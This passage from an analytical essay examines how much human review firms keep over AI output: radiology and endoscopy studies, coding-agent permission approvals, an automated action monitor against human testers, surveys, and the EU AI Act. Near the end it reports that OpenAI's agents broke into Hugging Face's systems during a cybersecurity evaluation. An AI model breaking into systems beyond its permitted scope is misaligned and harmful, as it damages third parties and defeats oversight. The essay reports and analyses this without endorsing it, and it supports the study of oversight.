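| 3p, plus 3p for any correct independent answer | 13.0% | 26.9 | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for a correct independent answer when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 23.6 | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image mostly led people to game the system. In 45% of cases they chose to answer independently and then gave the AI's answer anyway, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. The targeted bonus directed effort to the images where people usually do better than the AI, and their accuracy on those images rose by about 7 points.

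The overall gain of one point is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant, but its standardised size is only 0.09, and with 60 people per group a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The fall in reliance on the AI is far too large to attribute to chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because it increased their mental load. Multiplying images finished by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the bonus, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. An employer who pays for throughput would therefore have lost from the bonus, while one for whom wrong answers are expensive might have gained.

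Like Chow's rule, the targeted bonus works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. Reviewers earn no bonus for finding errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

### Where the savings came from

| Study | How people used the AI | Effect on time | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues; Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | One reading instead of two for low-risk cases | 44% fewer readings | 29% higher detection rate; interval cancers no worse |
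| Gommers's eye-tracking study | AI marks in view while reading | 30.8 seconds with AI, 29.4 without | Higher overall accuracy |
| Taib and colleagues | AI marks in view while reading | 25 seconds with no marks, 34 with four or more | 71% to 39% on cancers the AI missed |
| Agarwal and colleagues | AI probabilities in view while reading | 4% slower | No change on average |
| Holstein and colleagues, targeted bonus | Choice between accepting and answering alone | 7% fewer images finished | About one point higher, uncertain |

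AI saved time in MASAI because radiologists did fewer readings, not because they read faster. In the formula for AI-assisted review, the share of time saved, s, is about 44% in MASAI and slightly negative for Agarwal's radiologists, who took a little longer with AI. We should therefore not expect AI advice on every item to lower r. A firm that wants to spend less on review has to decide which items nobody will read, or which will get one reader instead of two.

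Many radiologists recommend that readers form an opinion before they see the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope adds that readers should write down their first impression, so that a department can later see whether the reader or the AI was right when they disagreed. The advice is sensible, but a first opinion does not help a reader who then combines it badly with the AI's, and the evidence for the practice is limited. Agarwal and colleagues had one group of 35 radiologists judge every case without AI before seeing its predictions, and found no evidence that this order affected diagnostic quality.

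Reading first also costs the full r on every item, so it makes sense only where errors are expensive enough to justify a second reader, above $121 in the worked example. MASAI compromised by using a second reading only for the cases the AI rated riskiest. Separate judgments matter most for errors that the AI misses, because a reader who sees no mark tends to stop looking.

### Loss of skill

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish endoscopy centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage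 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that they found the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors.

If the detection rate in the worked example fell by the same proportion, a fifth, a person would catch 63% of the errors they read instead of 80%. The screener and the person together would then catch only about half of all errors, and the review cost per caught error would rise from 4.2r to 5.3r. (The adenoma rate counts patients, not growths, so this only illustrates the size.)

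The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the difference. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss continues, levels off or reverses when a doctor goes back to working alone. According to the introduction to a later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recent studies of everyday practice have questioned whether the software raises detection at all. If it doesn't, hospitals that use it would be risking their doctors' skill for little benefit.

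Learning with AI may also build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and followed only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence. Its finding is compatible with the Polish result, because beginners can learn from the AI's marks where to look, while experts may stop searching for themselves.

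A firm can protect against skill loss by having people read a random sample of unflagged items. In the worked example, reading a tenth of them raises the number of items read per 1,000 from 135 to about 222, which adds about $173 at $2 per item. On average this catches less than one additional error, so the errors caught can't cover the expense. But it keeps people in practice, and it is the only way to estimate what the screener misses.

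Short studies also can't separate learning from growing deference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in ordinary hospital work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists disagreed with the AI much less often after an initial period, and then the rate levelled off. The paper concludes that this pattern is consistent both with learning when the AI was right and with deferring to it more.

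Early results have misled radiology once before. US hospitals adopted an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane blames the technology, but also how radiologists evaluated it and used it when reading mammograms.

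## How much review deployers keep in practice

Few firms publish how much of their AI's work people check. Coding agents are an exception, because the software records what its users allow it to do. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it can pause for permission before an action. Each pause calls for a small review, in which the developer reads the proposed action and allows or refuses it.

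### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do it by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step.

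The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. Only 32% supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, these users supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same data as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. The counts don't record whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns.

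Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But some companies may also check the results later, which Anthropic can't observe. The lower share on complex tasks fits the earlier argument about long tasks, since approving every step takes more time when there are more steps.

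By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Plans come up rarely and are worth disputing, while permission prompts can come up hundreds of times a day and mostly concern harmless commands.

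A 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful reading. To find out how well people check, Anthropic planted errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, but without their bonus. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that judges each action before it happens.

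| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, testers refused only six.

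By these numbers, a person might add little once the automated check is in place. Suppose reading a prompt takes ten seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or 28 cents, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. If the person is the only safeguard, approving every action pays for itself when a dangerous action costs more than about $20,000. If the automated check has already run, the person catches only six more of 1,053 dangerous actions, and the threshold rises to almost $490,000.

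Real developers are probably more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and the comparison leaves out how often the automated check blocks harmless commands. Its data from real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

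In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and stopped charging those users for the computing it needs. Checking each action now takes a little extra computing, which Anthropic pays for, instead of a person's time. Some human review remains. The program goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

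### What developers say about their own checking

Independent surveys have found that many people approve actions without looking closely. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

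The same people said they are more careful when the stakes are higher. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% would never give an agent full control of the machine. This resembles Chow's rule, except that review depends on the size of the possible loss instead of the AI's confidence.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of such adjustment among 203 developers. In its survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. For six of the seven kinds, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the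 others. A firm that followed the break-even rule would want these developers to review more closely. Perhaps they rely on tests later in the process, but the survey can't confirm this.

The autonomy an agent gets also depends more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the autonomy they reported giving, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security accounted for only 2%. An employer that lets developers choose how much autonomy to give may therefore get very uneven review of similar work.

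Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two checks catch different errors, because an agent can leak a password while writing a correct program, and the code won't show the leak. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

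Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers online and discarded almost two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, too quick or suspicious, so their percentages don't represent developers in general. Their respondents did describe a burden that working hours may not show. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

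### Errors behind a correct result

When developers stop approving steps, they usually still look at the result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe what such a check can miss. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered only by reading through its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's average happened to be similar to the group's.

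Reading an AI system's steps can take far longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes half an hour, or $50 for a reviewer who costs $100 an hour. Someone with a list of birthplaces could check the answer in a few minutes. This helps explain why firms tend to keep checking results but stop checking methods, even in work like science where the method matters.

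Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. Builders tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts instead, partly because these are easier to design. The person overseeing the system may then take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones", a term Madeleine Clare Elish took from the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

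This suggests that firms may also keep reviewers to shift losses onto others, a motive the break-even rule leaves out. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of decisions, an error costs $100, and a tired reviewer catches a tenth of the errors. The check prevents ten cents of losses per decision. If having a named reviewer also lets the firm shift half of the remaining losses onto that person or someone else, the firm saves another 45 cents. A 30-cent check is then profitable, although it prevents little harm. Review of this kind could survive competition for a long time.

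Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and that they secure access to the agent's records before anything goes wrong. These measures all raise the cost of review. Passi and Singh closely studied only one setting, so their evidence shows how review fails but not how often.

### What firms tell surveys

Surveys of firms look more reassuring, at least at first. For its *AI Adoption Research* (2026), DSIT, the UK government's technology department, commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. About one in six used AI. When asked how far people oversee its outputs or decisions, 84% of those firms reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none.

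But "input or checking" is broad enough that a firm whose staff type a request and read the reply could reasonably say yes. Most of the firms used AI in roughly that way, with 85% using it to process or generate text and only 7% using agents. The interviewers also spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know how colleagues use tools they found themselves. In follow-up interviews, many firms said they had adopted AI to stay competitive, and one called it "imperative to survival". This is evidence of pressure to use AI, but not necessarily of pressure to stop checking it.

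ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked about AI actions as well as outputs. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports answers from more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Of these, 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people step in only after an alert. Another 20% did not know, although many of them have jobs that involve checking this.

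Workers who use AI themselves report less checking than managers do. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. This figure is weak evidence because Resume Now sells help with job applications and publishes such surveys partly for publicity.

| Survey | Who answered | Most review | Least review |
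|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Technology leads at UK firms using AI | 67%: significant input or checking | 2%: none |
| ISACA | Audit, security and privacy professionals | 36%: people approve most actions first | 11%: people step in only after an alert |
| Salerno and colleagues | Software practitioners | 48%: read requests carefully | 21%: approve by default |
| Wu and colleagues | Developers who use agents | 52%: carefully review most or all code | 64%: often approve some kind of action without close review |
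| Resume Now | Employed US adults | – | 35%: rarely or only occasionally review output |

The surveys asked different people different questions, so the table can't show whether review has declined over time. People seem to report less review when they do the checking themselves and when the AI takes actions instead of only writing. Perhaps people who answered for whole firms described the policy, while those who do the checking described what they actually do.

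### Moderators and radiologists

Social media platforms have gone furthest in removing people from individual decisions, and software alone makes nearly all of TikTok's removals in the EU. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to move moderation work from Britain to other European offices and to use more AI, which put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk. It described the change as a reorganisation to concentrate safety work in fewer places. The Communication Workers Union objected that the announcement came just before staff were due to vote on union recognition.

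The announced job cuts therefore have several possible explanations, including cheaper labour elsewhere, better software and a dispute with a union. The number of jobs lost doesn't show how much each contributed, or how many posts people still review. Weak liability probably matters too, since a user whose post is removed by mistake rarely has a claim worth pursuing.

US demand for radiologists has stayed strong and their pay has risen since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because software would soon do better. One reason is that a missed cancer harms an identifiable patient, who can sue the doctor who signed the report. Another is that Medicare pays the practice a fee for reading a mammogram, and replacing the radiologist with software would remove that fee along with the cost of the radiologist.

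Radiologists' continued employment is poor evidence that people can earn a living by reviewing AI, because radiologists mostly still make the diagnosis themselves, with AI as an aid. A moderator who handles appeals, by contrast, checks a decision that software has already made. Radiologists' employment also depends on how many patients are screened. With the 44% fall in readings that the MASAI trial measured, the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women, so a hospital that expanded screening by that much would need no fewer radiologists. A hospital with a fixed number of patients might well need fewer.

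### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

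For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to check each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Except in some policing and border control cases, two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. An employer that sorts 50,000 job applications with AI could perhaps comply by training a few people to monitor the results and intervene. It would then pay for oversight per system rather than per application, which is less likely to put it at a competitive disadvantage, but no one would read most of the applications.

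Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company gains from lighter rules, but the testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, which supports its argument. In Passi and Singh's view, a stop button alone is not enough either, and Article 14 partly meets their conditions by requiring understanding and authority. It is still unknown whether firms will meet those requirements, because the postponed high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Apart from any early preparation, the law therefore has little effect on how European firms currently review AI.

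### Responses to the incidents of 2026

If firms kept review because they feared losses from errors, they should review more after a serious incident. Wu and colleagues did not find this pattern among individual developers. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

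A larger test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training, as Axios reported in August, and expanded its automated monitoring. This response suggests that publicity and the threat of regulation can make a developer act even when another company bears the first loss. But the pause added no reviewers, and the monitoring replaces a person's attention for most actions. This fits a liability condition under which firms buy whatever safeguard prevents losses most cheaply.

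Automated monitoring still relies on people to respond to alerts and, if necessary, shut the system down. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought it would take an hour or less. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly.
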